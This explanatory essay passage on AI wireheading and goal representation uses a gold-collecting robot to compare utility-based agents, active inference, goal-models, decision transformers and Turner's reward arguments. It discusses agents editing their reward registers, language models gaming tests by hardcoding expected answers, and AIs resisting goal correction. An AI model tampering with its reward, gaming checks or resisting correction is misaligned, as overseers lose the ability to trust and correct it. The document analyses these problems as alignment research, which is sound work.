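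Dmytry applied this to the Game of Life. The goal has to exist somewhere in the computer as a pattern of cells. The program might prove that a glider launched from a certain spot would hit those cells and change them so that the goal counted as achieved. It would launch the glider, and no blocks would ever appear. Dmytry could not see why the program should reject this solution, even if its designers disliked it.

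The reply was that the goal doesn't refer to any location inside the computer. In cousin_it's description, the program looks for a number that satisfies an equation. Returning a certain number might cause a glider to crash into the computer and change the stored equation into one that the number satisfies. But the number still doesn't satisfy the original equation, so the program skips it and tries the next.

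Suppose output 17 builds a million blocks, and output 23 builds none but fires a glider into the stored goal, changing "as many blocks as possible" to "no blocks needed". The program works out what the grid will look like after each output and counts the blocks. Output 17 scores a million and output 23 scores 0. The altered goal would make a difference only if the program read it afterwards, and by then the program has halted. Dewey gave Welch the same answer, but here the evaluator is plainly a physical object within the agent's reach.

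Another user, Vladimir Nesov, explained the point without equations. An AI's map of the world can show an event and the AI's own picture of that event as two separate things, so a goal can refer to the event and not the picture.

Dmytry's next and better question was whether the AI could distinguish between two events in the world that result in the same state of its map. He argued that a world full of paperclips would correspond to the same map as an enormous number of other possible worlds, including some not full of paperclips. He added that the AI's map could not be complete because the AI takes up only a small part of the universe. This is not a serious problem for cousin_it's program, which reasons from an exact description of a simple grid. But it matters a great deal for any machine that has to learn about its surroundings through its senses.

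Dmytry also complained that the program was only a narrow calculation, done in a sandbox and then copied into the world, and compared it to a thermostat that doesn't wirehead. Eugine_Nier, another participant in the thread, thought the mathematics was correct, though counterintuitive to people not used to self-describing programs. But he doubted that it showed as much as cousin_it believed. The program starts with a completely accurate model, takes no input from its surroundings, and searches extremely inefficiently.

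It also acts only once. The obvious remedy is to have that action build a second machine that can sense, learn and act repeatedly. But cousin_it conceded that it was unsatisfying to hand the whole problem to the first machine, and that nobody yet understood exactly how AIs should sense and modify themselves. Nesov had already worried, under the original post, that if each machine built a slightly worse successor than it should, the errors could add up to a disastrous result over trillions of steps. In reply, cousin_it said this need not happen with perfectly known physics and a proof checker, but he agreed that he did not know how to handle unknown physics.

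### Agents that learn what to aim at

Dmytry later wrote that he had never called such a program literally impossible. He thought self-improving machines were unlikely to turn out that way without an immense amount of manual work. He thereby conceded that such a program is possible in principle, which Welch had denied. An agent can evaluate futures by what happens in the world, even when it could reach the hardware that does the evaluating. The view still needs more support for machines that learn.

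In Tyler's newsgroup thread, Welch said he expected that no practical AI would look ahead at all possible futures, as Dewey's formulas require. Instead, it would learn from experience which choice had worked best in similar circumstances and make that choice again. Tyler replied that predicting a reward usually requires first predicting one's future circumstances, and that the brain contains an elaborate world simulator for this purpose. If Welch was right about practical machines, Dewey's answer would still be valid but would apply to few of them.

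A second difficulty arises when an agent that plans must also learn its goal. Dewey's preferred design, the value learner, is uncertain which utility function is correct and updates its beliefs from experience. The LessWrong post *value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose it gives each possibility a 50 per cent chance and can find out for a small penalty. If it judges this plan by its present mixture of goals, finding out is a waste, because delivering to either place is worth exactly half under that mixture. To deliver the sandwich sensibly, the drone has to judge each plan by the goal it will have after learning more. But Dewey had said that his simpler agent did not judge plans by a future goal. The designers must therefore make sure that only genuine evidence about the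 customer can change the drone's goal.

Everitt and Hutter show that this can fail badly when the evidence is a reward. Their first value-learning agent assumes that the reward it sees in any state is the true utility of that state. Suppose the gold robot learns in this way and considers writing 1,000 in its register beside an empty tray. It predicts that it would then see a reward of 1,000 and conclude that an empty tray is worth 1,000, so it gives the plan that value now. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser does, so it wireheads even though its utility function is over states of the world.

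Everitt and Hutter's solution is to limit which actions the agent may consider. The agent makes two predictions of the reward in each state that an action might lead to, one from its world model and one from its current beliefs about the true utility function. If the predictions differ, it may not take the action. The robot's world model predicts a reward of 1,000 after it edits the register. Unless the robot already believes that empty trays are very valuable, its beliefs about utility make that reward unlikely, so it may not edit. Everitt and Hutter prove that the reward drops out of the calculation for the remaining actions, and the agent chooses by expected utility under its current beliefs. It can still learn from the rewards it receives. The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it assumes that the two predictions agree whenever nobody has tampered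 with anything. They leave open how to give an agent beliefs that reliably meet this condition.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) still recommends model-based utility functions as the way to avoid self-delusion, but he argues that people cannot adequately state their values as rules, so machines should learn them statistically. The agent's design then requires it to update its utility function as it learns, while its current function may give it a reason to resist the update. Hibbard calls this an inconsistency between the agent's utility function and its definition, and proposes avoiding it with agents that model themselves.

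In all these designs, someone decides in advance how the agent will evaluate futures, even when the agent has to learn what is valuable. Nobody writes such a rule for a machine that learns to choose through training. Dewey's formulas show that such a machine could end up evaluating futures by how much gold they contain, but they give no reason to expect that it will.

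## The view that goals are a kind of belief

Dewey, Hibbard and cousin_it separate the agent's model of the world from its utility function. Other researchers give the agent only expectations, some of which it makes true by acting. Such a robot digs because it expects to see gold in its tray, and an empty tray contradicts that expectation. On this view, the robot has no separate score that it could come to want instead of the gold.

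### Expecting gold and digging for it

The best-developed theory of this kind is active inference, which grew out of neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. In this theory, the surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of the probability that the agent's model gave it, so less likely observations are more surprising. An agent can reduce surprise by changing its model, as in perception and learning, or by acting to change what it observes. Surprise is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the agent minimises an upper bound on it, called free energy.

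To choose between plans, the agent estimates the free energy that each would lead to. Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, divide this expected free energy into two parts:

expected free energy of a plan = risk + ambiguity

They usually compute the risk from states of the world, but they also describe a version based on observations, which is easier to illustrate:

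risk = Σ Q(*o*) × ln(Q(*o*) / C(*o*))

ambiguity = Σ Q(*s*) × H(*o* | *s*)

Here *o* is an observation, and Q(*o*) is the probability the agent gives it under the plan. C(*o*) is the probability with which the agent "expects" that observation before it considers any plan, and C represents the goal. The risk is 0 when Q and C match, and it grows as they diverge. In the ambiguity term, *s* is a state of the world, and H(*o* | *s*) is the entropy of the observations in that state. This entropy measures how unsure the agent would be about what it will see even if it knew the state.

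Suppose the gold robot expects to see gold with probability 0.9. It can dig in a hill, where it predicts gold with probability 0.8, or wait beside the empty tray. Its camera is clear, so neither plan has any ambiguity.

| Plan | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digging in the hill | 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.044 | 0 | 0.044 |
| Waiting by the tray | 1 × ln(1/0.1) = 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 |

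The robot then gives each plan a probability proportional to exp(−expected free energy), about 91 per cent for digging and 9 per cent for waiting. It takes the more likely action, so in this sense it digs because it infers that it will dig.

Ambiguity can change the choice. Suppose a muddy river certainly contains a bar, but the camera would miss it one time in ten. The robot would see gold with probability 0.9, which is the probability it expects, so the risk is 0. But the ambiguity is −0.9 × ln 0.9 − 0.1 × ln 0.1 = 0.325, so the robot prefers an 80 per cent chance of gold in the hill to a certain bar that it might not see.

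Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use a formula with a third term, novelty, which favours plans that teach the agent how its world works. One of their tests is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a cue elsewhere that reveals which arm it is. They found that the extra terms were enough to make agents seek information. Methods that aim only at the preferred outcome have no built-in reason to do so.

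### Whether reward has gone or only changed its name

The robot in this example receives no reward signal and has no utility function, but both are easy to add. Da Costa and colleagues build an agent's expectations out of a reward *R* by making C(*o*) proportional to exp(β × *R*(*o*)), where β measures how strongly the reward motivates the agent. If seeing gold is worth 1 and seeing none is worth 0, a β of about 2.2 gives the robot's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Rewards can also be derived from expectations by taking logarithms, which turns 0.9 into a reward of −0.105 and 0.1 into a reward of −2.303. Da Costa and colleagues write that "log priors can be interpreted as reward functions and vice-versa".

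The two descriptions can still lead to different actions. Suppose the robot also knows of a vein where it is certain to find gold in plain view. A robot that maximised the logarithmic reward would go there, since it would get −0.105 instead of an average of −0.545 at the hill. A robot that minimised expected free energy would choose the hill, where expected free energy is 0.044, compared with ln(1/0.9) = 0.105 at the vein. The vein scores worse because the robot expects gold nine times in ten, and certain gold is further from that expectation than the hill's odds are. Minimising the risk means maximising the expected logarithmic reward plus the entropy of the predicted observations, so uncertainty about what the robot will observe counts in an option's favour.

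Da Costa and colleagues prove that this difference disappears as β grows without limit. If the robot expects gold with probability 0.999, the vein scores 0.001 and the hill 0.882, so it goes to the vein.

They also prove that the standard method of active inference is guaranteed to find the most rewarding action only when it plans one step ahead, because it scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose there is gold behind a door, equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the robot will see which once the door is open. Any fixed sequence finds the gold at most half the time, so a stream with a 60 per cent chance of gold looks better. Yet a robot that opened the door and looked would always find the gold. A newer method, sophisticated inference, lets later actions depend on what the agent has seen. It is optimal over any finite number of steps if β is unlimited and the agent infers the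 state of the world exactly.

So active inference still ranks outcomes, under another name, and adds a preference for information and for keeping options open. But it removes the special channel through which reward arrives. When an agent has to learn what is rewarding, Da Costa and colleagues treat the reward as one more thing the agent observes.

Like expected utility, the formula works equally well whether the robot expects to see bars in the tray or 1,000 in its register, so it does not settle whether the robot pursues the gold or the counter. Welch could add that some circuit has to compute expected free energy too, but Dewey's answer also applies here. The robot scores plans by its current expectations, so a plan to rewrite C and then sit beside an empty tray still scores 2.303.

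### The dark room

*Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses the objection that if agents avoided surprise, they would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. The paper is written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

The theorist Thornton poses a dilemma. How surprising something is depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. If an agent has no real model and only counts how often each sensation occurs, it should go straight to the nearest dark room. But if it can have any model, then every behaviour is unsurprising under some model, and the theory becomes true by definition.

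Friston replies that surprise exists only in relation to a model. A dark room minimises the entropy of the sensory signals themselves, whereas an agent minimises their entropy given its model. Animals that have evolved to live in caves will stay in the dark room, but an animal that has evolved to expect a varied world will find it surprising and leave. The gold robot also leaves, because a dark room scores 2.303, the same as the empty tray.

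Thornton answers by imagining four camera robots at a football ground. All of them minimise surprise, but they have different models and so respond differently when a blob of pink pixels appears in the picture. One robot's model makes blobs the most probable kind of image, so it does nothing. Another's makes untextured areas improbable, so it wanders off until it is in front of a tartan flag in a back room. A robot that understands football recognises the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston says that for any given environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and that selection will favour it. The philosopher Clark objects that many animals live in the same wood, each adapted to it in its own way. Friston grants that minimising surprise is a tautology on its own, but argues that the free-energy principle explains how organisms do it, including why they need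 perception.

His reply explains why an agent with the right expectations leaves the room, but not where those expectations come from. An animal may get them from evolution, but the gold robot's designers have to write in the 0.9, just as Dewey's designers have to write *U*.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, revived the objection and compared Friston's reply to an earlier argument by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner held that reinforcement explains all behaviour, and when Noam Chomsky pointed out that people talk to themselves without reward, Skinner said that they reinforce themselves. Sun and Firestone worry that self-prediction is just as empty an explanation. If we dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and give to charity because we predict that we will do good deeds, no behaviour could count against the theory.

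On this view, a thirsty person predicts that she is drinking, and she can remove the prediction error either by drinking or by predicting that she won't drink. The second may well be easier, so the view has to explain why she drinks. Similarly, the gold robot could remove its error by lowering its expectation of gold. This would be much like editing the counter, since it would remove the discrepancy without producing any gold. An agent that only had to make its predictions and observations agree would therefore have a built-in way to wirehead.

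Seth, Millidge and colleagues (*Curious Inferences*, 2020) reply that an agent minimising prediction error over the long term will explore, and so leave dark rooms. Sun and Firestone had already doubted that this explains why people ride rollercoasters or give to charity. It doesn't explain collecting gold either, because a curious robot would leave the room but have no particular reason to bring any back.

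### Goals as models

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, adopts the idea that beliefs and goals are the same kind of thing, but not the mathematics. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes describing an agent's goal as a goal-model, which is like a world model except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. One can then ask how far the world model is from the goal-model and whether an action brings them closer. These questions make no sense if the goal is a utility function.

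Ngo calls utility functions global but shallow, and goal-models local but deep. A utility function has to assign a number to every possible world, so it usually depends on simple features, such as how many bars are in a tray. A goal-model represents one ideal in detail. For example, an architect who wants to build a great cathedral knows how its parts should fit together. She may not be able to score a cathedral that falls short, or say what chance of getting one design she would accept in exchange for another, and Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions to ask her. She keeps moving towards her ideal, as a rocket locked on to a target keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be.

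This view fits best when the agent is already close to its goal. Ngo accepts that a school student who wants to run a major company must first choose between plans by how likely they are to work. He suggests that people ultimately make such choices to keep seeing themselves in a certain way, for instance as successful or good.

The gold robot raises two further difficulties for this view. It may have to choose between a likely small find and an unlikely large one, and an image of the ideal doesn't determine how to weigh size against probability. Also, no single image corresponds to "as much gold as possible". A robot whose goal-model showed a full tray would have no reason to start on a second.

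Ngo acknowledges that the idea is unfinished, writing, "I don't actually know what a world-model is." He is dissatisfied with defining a world-model by the observations it predicts, which he compares to defining a parliament by the laws it produces. He is interested in how multiple partial models that sometimes disagree arrive at a single prediction, but he has no worked-out account of this.

Amir, Niv and Langdon (2024), in *States as goal-directed concepts*, make the notion of distance exact. They measure how far an agent's policy is from a desired set of experiences, using the same kind of formula as the risk above, and have the agent learn by reducing that distance. But like Bowling and colleagues, they define a goal by the agent's preferences, which determine the set of experiences it desires. Their mathematics supports Ngo's description of moving towards a goal, but does not treat the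 goal as a belief.

### Acting by predicting success

The decision transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a working system that chooses actions purely by prediction. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, on records of games and simulated robots. Each record listed what the player saw, what it did and how much reward was still to come. To make the system play, a user enters a high figure for the reward to come, and the network predicts which action is likely to be next. This is roughly a prediction of what a player who went on to do that well would have done in the same situation.

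A commenter under Ngo's post offers decision transformers as a toy version of goal-models. Such a system needs no utility or reward function while it acts, and its beliefs never change. It may not even be able to report how likely it is to reach the goal. It still performs decently and takes little compute to run, but the commenter also lists three faults.

The system may not choose the action most likely to succeed. Suppose the records show that 90 robots dug on the plain, where 18 found gold, and 10 dug in the hill, where 8 did. Since 18 of the 26 successful robots dug on the plain, a robot that copies them will choose the plain 69 per cent of the time, although it is four times as likely to find gold in the hill.

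It also doesn't account for cause and effect. If the robots in the records dug deep only when their operators had seen gold on a geologist's map, and the records leave out the map, deep digging will seem to cause success. The new robot, which has no map, will dig deep everywhere.

Finally, the robot's choices depend on implicit predictions about how it will act later. Suppose a mine is rich but safe only for robots that prop up the roof, and most robots in the records did not. The new robot may avoid the mine because it predicts that it won't prop up the roof either. According to the commenter, fully correcting this fault requires searching the tree of possible futures, which can take a lot of computation. The commenter adds that people often make similar mistakes, because they ask what someone in their position would do instead of what would work.

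Planning methods that treat the goal as an assumed fact have a related problem, which Nuijten and colleagues call optimistic inference. If a robot reasons from the premise that it will come home with gold, it may infer that the ice on a frozen lake will hold, and walk across. The premise makes lucky events look likely even though the robot has no control over them. One correction they describe prevents the robot from treating chance as something it can influence, which turns the calculation back into maximising expected reward. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that proper planning by expected free energy needs a planning correction as well as the terms that reward information. In three grid worlds, the full method did better than versions that lacked either. Ordinary reasoning from beliefs is therefore not enough for planning,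 even when one of the beliefs is that the goal will be reached.

The target number given to a decision transformer still has to refer to something. Suppose the training records list each robot's counter reading, and the only robots that ever reached 1,000 had edited their counters. Given a target of 1,000, the network will predict that the robot edits its counter.

### Which should change, the mind or the world?

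Philosophers distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. A belief should change if it doesn't match the world, whereas a desire that the world doesn't match gives the agent a reason to change the world. According to the Humean theory of motivation, an action needs both a belief and a desire, so beliefs alone can't move anyone to act.

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply to Sun and Firestone that goals and predictions do not essentially differ. They describe direction of fit as a matter of "constant negotiation" that depends on precision, which is the agent's confidence in a prediction. A body that predicts healthy glucose levels with very high precision keeps predicting them in a famine, and so looks for food. Other expectations change in response to evidence. A girl who sees herself as brilliant at mathematics may work to make it true, but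 if she finds that she isn't very good, she revises her view of herself, and what was a goal becomes an ordinary belief.

The philosopher Colin Klein argues that high precision alone is not enough. *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) explains his objection with the prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water". If evidence can easily revise this prediction, a few hours without water will weaken it, and the agent will not be driven to drink. If nothing can revise it, the agent will keep drinking after learning that the water is contaminated. Adding exceptions for contamination, fasting and every other case would make the prediction impossibly long. A Humean agent only has to change what it wants to drink, and can leave its other beliefs as they are.

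Junker and colleagues reply that people have treated two different theories as one. In the first, which they call optimistic predictive processing, the agent has stubborn, overoptimistic beliefs about what it will observe, and Klein's objection applies. The second, preference predictive processing, began with work by Friston and others in 2015 and is the one that uses expected free energy. Its standard models store the agent's beliefs about its surroundings in two tables, one for what each state looks like and one for how actions change states. They store the preferred outcomes, C, in a third table, which the rules for learning about the world do not change.

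Many researchers still call the contents of the third table beliefs. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), for example, describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. Junker and colleagues answer that "belief" in this technical sense means only a probability distribution, which has no direction of fit of its own. Its direction depends on how the rest of the system uses it. The distribution functions as a desire if the system scores plans by it and does not correct it to match what the agent observes. This seems right, and it means the most successful version of the view has reintroduced the division between beliefs and desires.

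### Lewis's argument

In *Desire as Belief* (1988), the philosopher David Lewis attacked a different way of reducing desires to beliefs. On the view he considered, to want something is to believe that it would be good, and the strength of the desire equals the probability one gives to that belief. Lewis argued that this conflicts with the standard mathematics of decisions. In its simplest form, where things are either good or not, the argument runs as follows:

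1. Suppose that, whatever the robot has learned, its desire to dig equals the probability it gives to "digging is good".
2. Decision theory measures how desirable digging is by averaging the value of the possible worlds in which the robot digs, weighted by how probable each is if it digs. Learning that it will dig therefore leaves the desirability unchanged.
3. By step 1, learning that it will dig must also leave the probability of "digging is good" unchanged. The two propositions must be statistically independent.
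4. Independence has to survive whatever the robot learns, but some evidence destroys it.

For step 4, suppose the robot assigns a probability of one quarter to each of four cases: it digs and digging is good, it digs and digging isn't good, it doesn't dig and digging is good, and it doesn't dig and digging isn't good. Its belief that digging is good and its desire to dig are then both one half. Now it learns that it will dig, or that digging is good, or both. This rules out only the last case. Digging is good in two of the three remaining cases, which are equally likely, so the probability that it is good rises to two thirds. But the robot's desire to dig depends only on the two cases in which it digs. Both remain and are still equally likely, so the desire is still one half.

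Huw Price replied in 1989 that the strength of the desire should equal the probability that digging is good *if the robot digs*. That probability is one half both before and after the new evidence, so the conflict disappears. In *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis accepted that the revised equation was consistent, but argued that it amounts to the claim that all agents necessarily share some basic desire, rather than the claim that desires are beliefs.

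One can also object that step 2 holds in evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about which world one is in, but may fail in causal decision theory, which Lewis favoured. In causal decision theory, only the effects of digging count, and learning that one will dig can change how desirable digging is. However, dropping Lewis's assumptions about learning may not be enough to avoid his result, because Horacio Arló Costa, John Collins and Isaac Levi proved a similar one in 1995 for an agent that never updates its beliefs.

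Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit offer another reply to Lewis's proof in *Desire beyond Belief* (2004). The proof assumes that "digging is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the evidence arrives. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, the sentence may express a different proposition afterwards. Several theories of ethics do make goodness depend on the agent in this way, but the reply doesn't help anyone who thinks that goodness is independent of people's states of mind.

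None of this refutes active inference, because expecting to see gold is not the same as believing that gold is good. Junker and colleagues quote a remark by Lewis that is more relevant to the robot: "Any values can go with any credences" (credences are degrees of belief). The remark holds for a robot with a separate table for C, because its designers can combine any preferred outcomes with any picture of the world.

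### When no gold appears

Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers to see red but finds only blue. It learns that its world is blue but still prefers red. An expectation functions as a goal because the agent scores its plans by it, and because failing to observe what the agent expects does not by itself weaken the expectation. The agent may still learn new preferences, as when it discovers that water is contaminated, but it needs some reason other than not having observed what it expected.

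Suppose two gold robots have each found gold in nine holes out of ten, and then each dig twenty empty holes. Both now forecast gold with a probability of 9/30, or 0.3. The first robot keeps its preferred probability of seeing gold at 0.9. The second lets its preferred probability fall to 0.3 with the forecast, so waiting beside an empty tray, which used to score 2.303, now scores ln(1/0.7) = 0.357. If someone then shows both robots a vein certain to contain gold, the first scores the vein at 0.105 and waiting at 2.303, so it digs. The second scores the vein at ln(1/0.3) = 1.204, which is worse than the 0.357 for waiting, so it stays where it is.

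## The view that reward teaches an agent without being what it wants

In active inference, designers write an agent's preferences into a table. Designers who train a machine by reward instead send it a number after its actions, which changes its behaviour. Welch assumed that a machine trained this way pursues the number. Defenders of the fourth position disagree and give two accounts of what the number does. On the causal account, reward alters the network that chooses actions, and the network need not represent reward at all. On the evidential account, the agent attends to reward, but as information about what is valuable, much as a cook checks a meat thermometer without wanting a high reading for its own sake.

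### What one update does

A policy is the mapping from situations to actions that a trained system carries out. In a neural network, the policy depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Policy-gradient methods let the network try an action and then adjust the parameters according to the reward. The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, changes a parameter θ as follows:

change in θ = α × *r* × (slope of ln π(*a*) as θ rises)

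Here *r* is the reward, and π(*a*) is the probability the policy assigned to the action it took. The learning rate, α, sets the step size. The slope gives the direction to move θ to make that action more likely, and reward enters the formula only as a multiplier.

Suppose the gold robot has a single parameter and two options, digging or waiting beside the tray. It digs with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), and θ starts at 0, so it digs half the time. On its first trip it digs, finds a bar and receives a reward of 1. For this policy the slope is 1 minus the probability of digging, or 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, θ rises by 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability of digging rises to 0.62. Other rewards for the same action would have had these effects:

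| Reward after digging | Change in θ | New probability of digging |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.99 |

The slope is the same in every row, and the reward only scales it (a negative reward also reverses it). The update leaves the robot with a new value of θ, which makes it dig more often, but no record of the reward. If the builders then ended the training and removed the counter, the robot would keep digging just as often.

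But the formula is also, in a sense, directed at reward. Suppose waiting always brings a reward of 0. The robot digs half the time, and each dig raises θ by 0.5. It waits the other half, which leaves θ unchanged, so the average change is 0.25. This equals the rate at which the robot's expected reward rises with θ, so training by this method moves towards higher reward. Whether the trained policy itself aims at reward is a separate question.

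### Turner's two claims

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, usually will not come to value their reward signal for its own sake and above everything else. He also argued that reward works as a schedule for strengthening some ways of thinking, rather than as a utility function, which would express how good an outcome is.

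Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. This definition concerns only the agent's choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally.

To support the first claim, Turner describes someone eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the bite, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Thoughts about reward grow stronger only if the person was already having them. Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The robot later learns that the button strengthens whatever it has just been doing. It could press the button itself, and so become more inclined to press it again, but it has never based a decision on getting this reinforcement. If it already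 plans in order to clear away trash, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that spends its time pressing the button isn't clearing trash. Dewey gave Welch the same answer about goals that designers write, and Turner applies it to goals that training produces.

The formula only partly supports this account, because it makes an action more likely without specifying the thought behind it. Turner first wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he corrected this to say that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, because his first claim is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. Many different changes inside a network could make it dig more often, and some might involve a representation of reward.

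A common objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected our ancestors for passing on their genes, yet people do not generally make this their goal. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward. This is a good answer, but the same point applies to gold. While the robot trains, the number of bars in the tray, the number in the camera's picture and the figure in the register all rise together, so selection alone gives no more reason to expect a robot that wants the bars than one that wants the figure.

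Accidents are a more serious problem. Suppose the robot chooses between digging and editing its register, and it edits one time in a thousand. Once, it writes 1,000, which arrives as its reward. With a learning rate of 1, the formula adds 999 to the parameter for editing, and from then on the robot edits practically every time. Practical methods change the parameters by smaller amounts, but repeated accidents would still make editing more likely. By Turner's definition, a robot that edited its register reliably would be a reward optimizer, even if nothing inside it referred to reward. He advises keeping the button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do.

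His second claim is partly a matter of description. A reward of 10 instead of 1 made the robot's step ten times as large, but it did not teach the robot that a bar is worth ten times as much. Over a long training, though, relative sizes matter. If the hill gives a reward of 1 and the river gives 2, and the robot keeps trying both, it will end up at the river. Turner answers that the theorems guaranteeing this kind of result assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, he writes, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force us to travel there and take it. His answer is convincing for rewards the agent never encounters, but less convincing for the hill and the river, since the robot keeps trying both.

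Turner accepts that reward can become one of an agent's goals. He thinks most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He expects intelligent trained agents to care about reward too, but less than they care about other things.

### Agents that plan with learned values

In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. "Model-free" means that the designers do not build in a world model for planning, though the network may develop something like one. He has since explained that he limited only his analysis to these methods, and that he thinks the lesson applies more widely, except to systems that get most of their power from an explicit search for high reward, as AIXI does.

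Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, had already considered planning agents in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay Turner quotes. The agent Byrnes describes learns a world model, and it learns from the rewards it receives how much reward to expect from the things in that model. It cannot evaluate the real reward function on hypothetical cases, so it chooses plans using its learned values.

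Byrnes compares this to an agent with desires and a little demon that edits them. The demon knows nothing about the world but can see the reward signal. When a reward differs from what the agent's desires implied, the demon changes the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about. Together, the agent and demon maximise reward, but the agent by itself pursues the things that the demon has made desirable. Byrnes concludes that the agent's goal is generally not to maximise the reward signal.

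The signal could still become one of those things, since a clever agent can think about its own reward. Byrnes distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, which is a wish for more reward if all else is equal, from a strong one, in which the agent cares about nothing else. He thinks that almost all people have at most the weak drive. One of his reasons is a principle he calls "finders keepers", which one can illustrate with the gold robot. The demon acts on the prediction error:

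prediction error = reward received − reward predicted

When the robot first sees a bar in its tray, it predicts 0 and receives 1. The error is 1, so the demon makes bars more desirable, and keeps doing so until the robot predicts 1. Later the robot discovers that a register delivers its reward. The next bar again brings a reward of 1, as the robot predicted. The error is 0, so the demon does nothing and the register gains no appeal. Byrnes also mentions a possible bias in the other direction, towards crediting simple sensory signals over abstract concepts.

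Other critics of Turner argue that if an agent chooses plans by their estimated future reward, and its estimates are accurate, it will maximise reward whatever it first learned to like. They expect this tendency to grow with intelligence, because more intelligent agents make better estimates.

Which side is right depends on what the estimate can be based on. Suppose the robot has never edited its register but understands the circuit perfectly. If its estimate is a forecast that uses everything it knows, the robot predicts a reward of 1,000 for editing, and it edits. If its estimate is a set of likings that only experienced rewards can change, editing has no appeal until the robot has tried it. AIXI makes such forecasts, while the agent Byrnes describes relies mostly on likings. Turner's first claim can therefore hold for some planning agents and fail for others.

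### Whether reward hacking refutes Turner

Turner argued that people use "reward hacking" for two different things. In reward optimisation, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting its reward function to return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to do what earns reward. When language models began to cheat on their tasks, for instance by writing programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem, some readers concluded that reward must be the models' target. Turner disagreed because he classed nearly all the observed cheating as specification gaming, which his essay had not addressed.

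This answers the objection that cheating refutes Turner's view, but it doesn't make the cheating evidence for that view. A model could write a program that contains the answers because it aims at reward, because it aims at passing tests, or merely because it has acquired a habit. Turner says that nobody can yet reliably tell such motives apart, even when a model's written reasoning mentions reward. Experiments on trained systems have tried to distinguish them.

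Turner also now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. He had argued that reward-seeking would have to take hold early in training, before a system had a concept of reward. But a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen. It may also have absorbed from that text the stereotype that clever AIs seek reward. He still predicts that standard training will not spontaneously produce a system that reliably prefers raising its reward signal to completing its tasks.

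### Goals as hypotheses about something outside

The evidential account is older. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, wanted an AI that would let its programmers correct its goals. An AI that is certain of its goals has a reason to refuse correction, since it judges any change by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky therefore proposed "external reference semantics", in which the AI treats the description of its goal as a possibly wrong or incomplete hypothesis about something outside itself.

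He compared three ways in which an AI might think of its goal. For the gold robot, they would work like this:

| How the robot thinks of its goal | Result |
|---|---|
| "Collect whatever my concept of gold contains" | It can change the concept to include sand, and so wirehead |
| "Collect heavy yellow metal" | It has no reason to change the concept, but it resists builders who tell it that brass doesn't count |
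| "Collect what my builders mean by gold, which is probably heavy yellow metal" | It has no reason to change the concept, and it accepts the correction about brass |

Yudkowsky argued that a concept in ordinary use is already about the thing it refers to, and that a mind needs a second concept to think about the first one as a concept. He was answering the objection that a robot can reach only its own thoughts about gold, never the gold itself. The AI needs to distinguish a thing from its concept of that thing, so that it does not expect to turn the sky green by editing its concept of the sky.

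He gave a numerical example of how such an AI would learn from its programmers. The AI thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that some action is Friendly, his word for behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them. If the action is Friendly, there is an 80 per cent chance that the programmers will say so. If it isn't, there is a 1 per cent chance that they will say it is by mistake. When the AI reads "X is Friendly", its confidence rises to

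(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 99.86 per cent

The message is strong evidence because the programmers are 80 times as likely to type it when it is true. If the AI knows that it typed the message itself, it learns nothing from it, because the words would appear whether or not the action was Friendly. Both 0.8 and 0.01 become 1, and the formula gives 90 per cent again.

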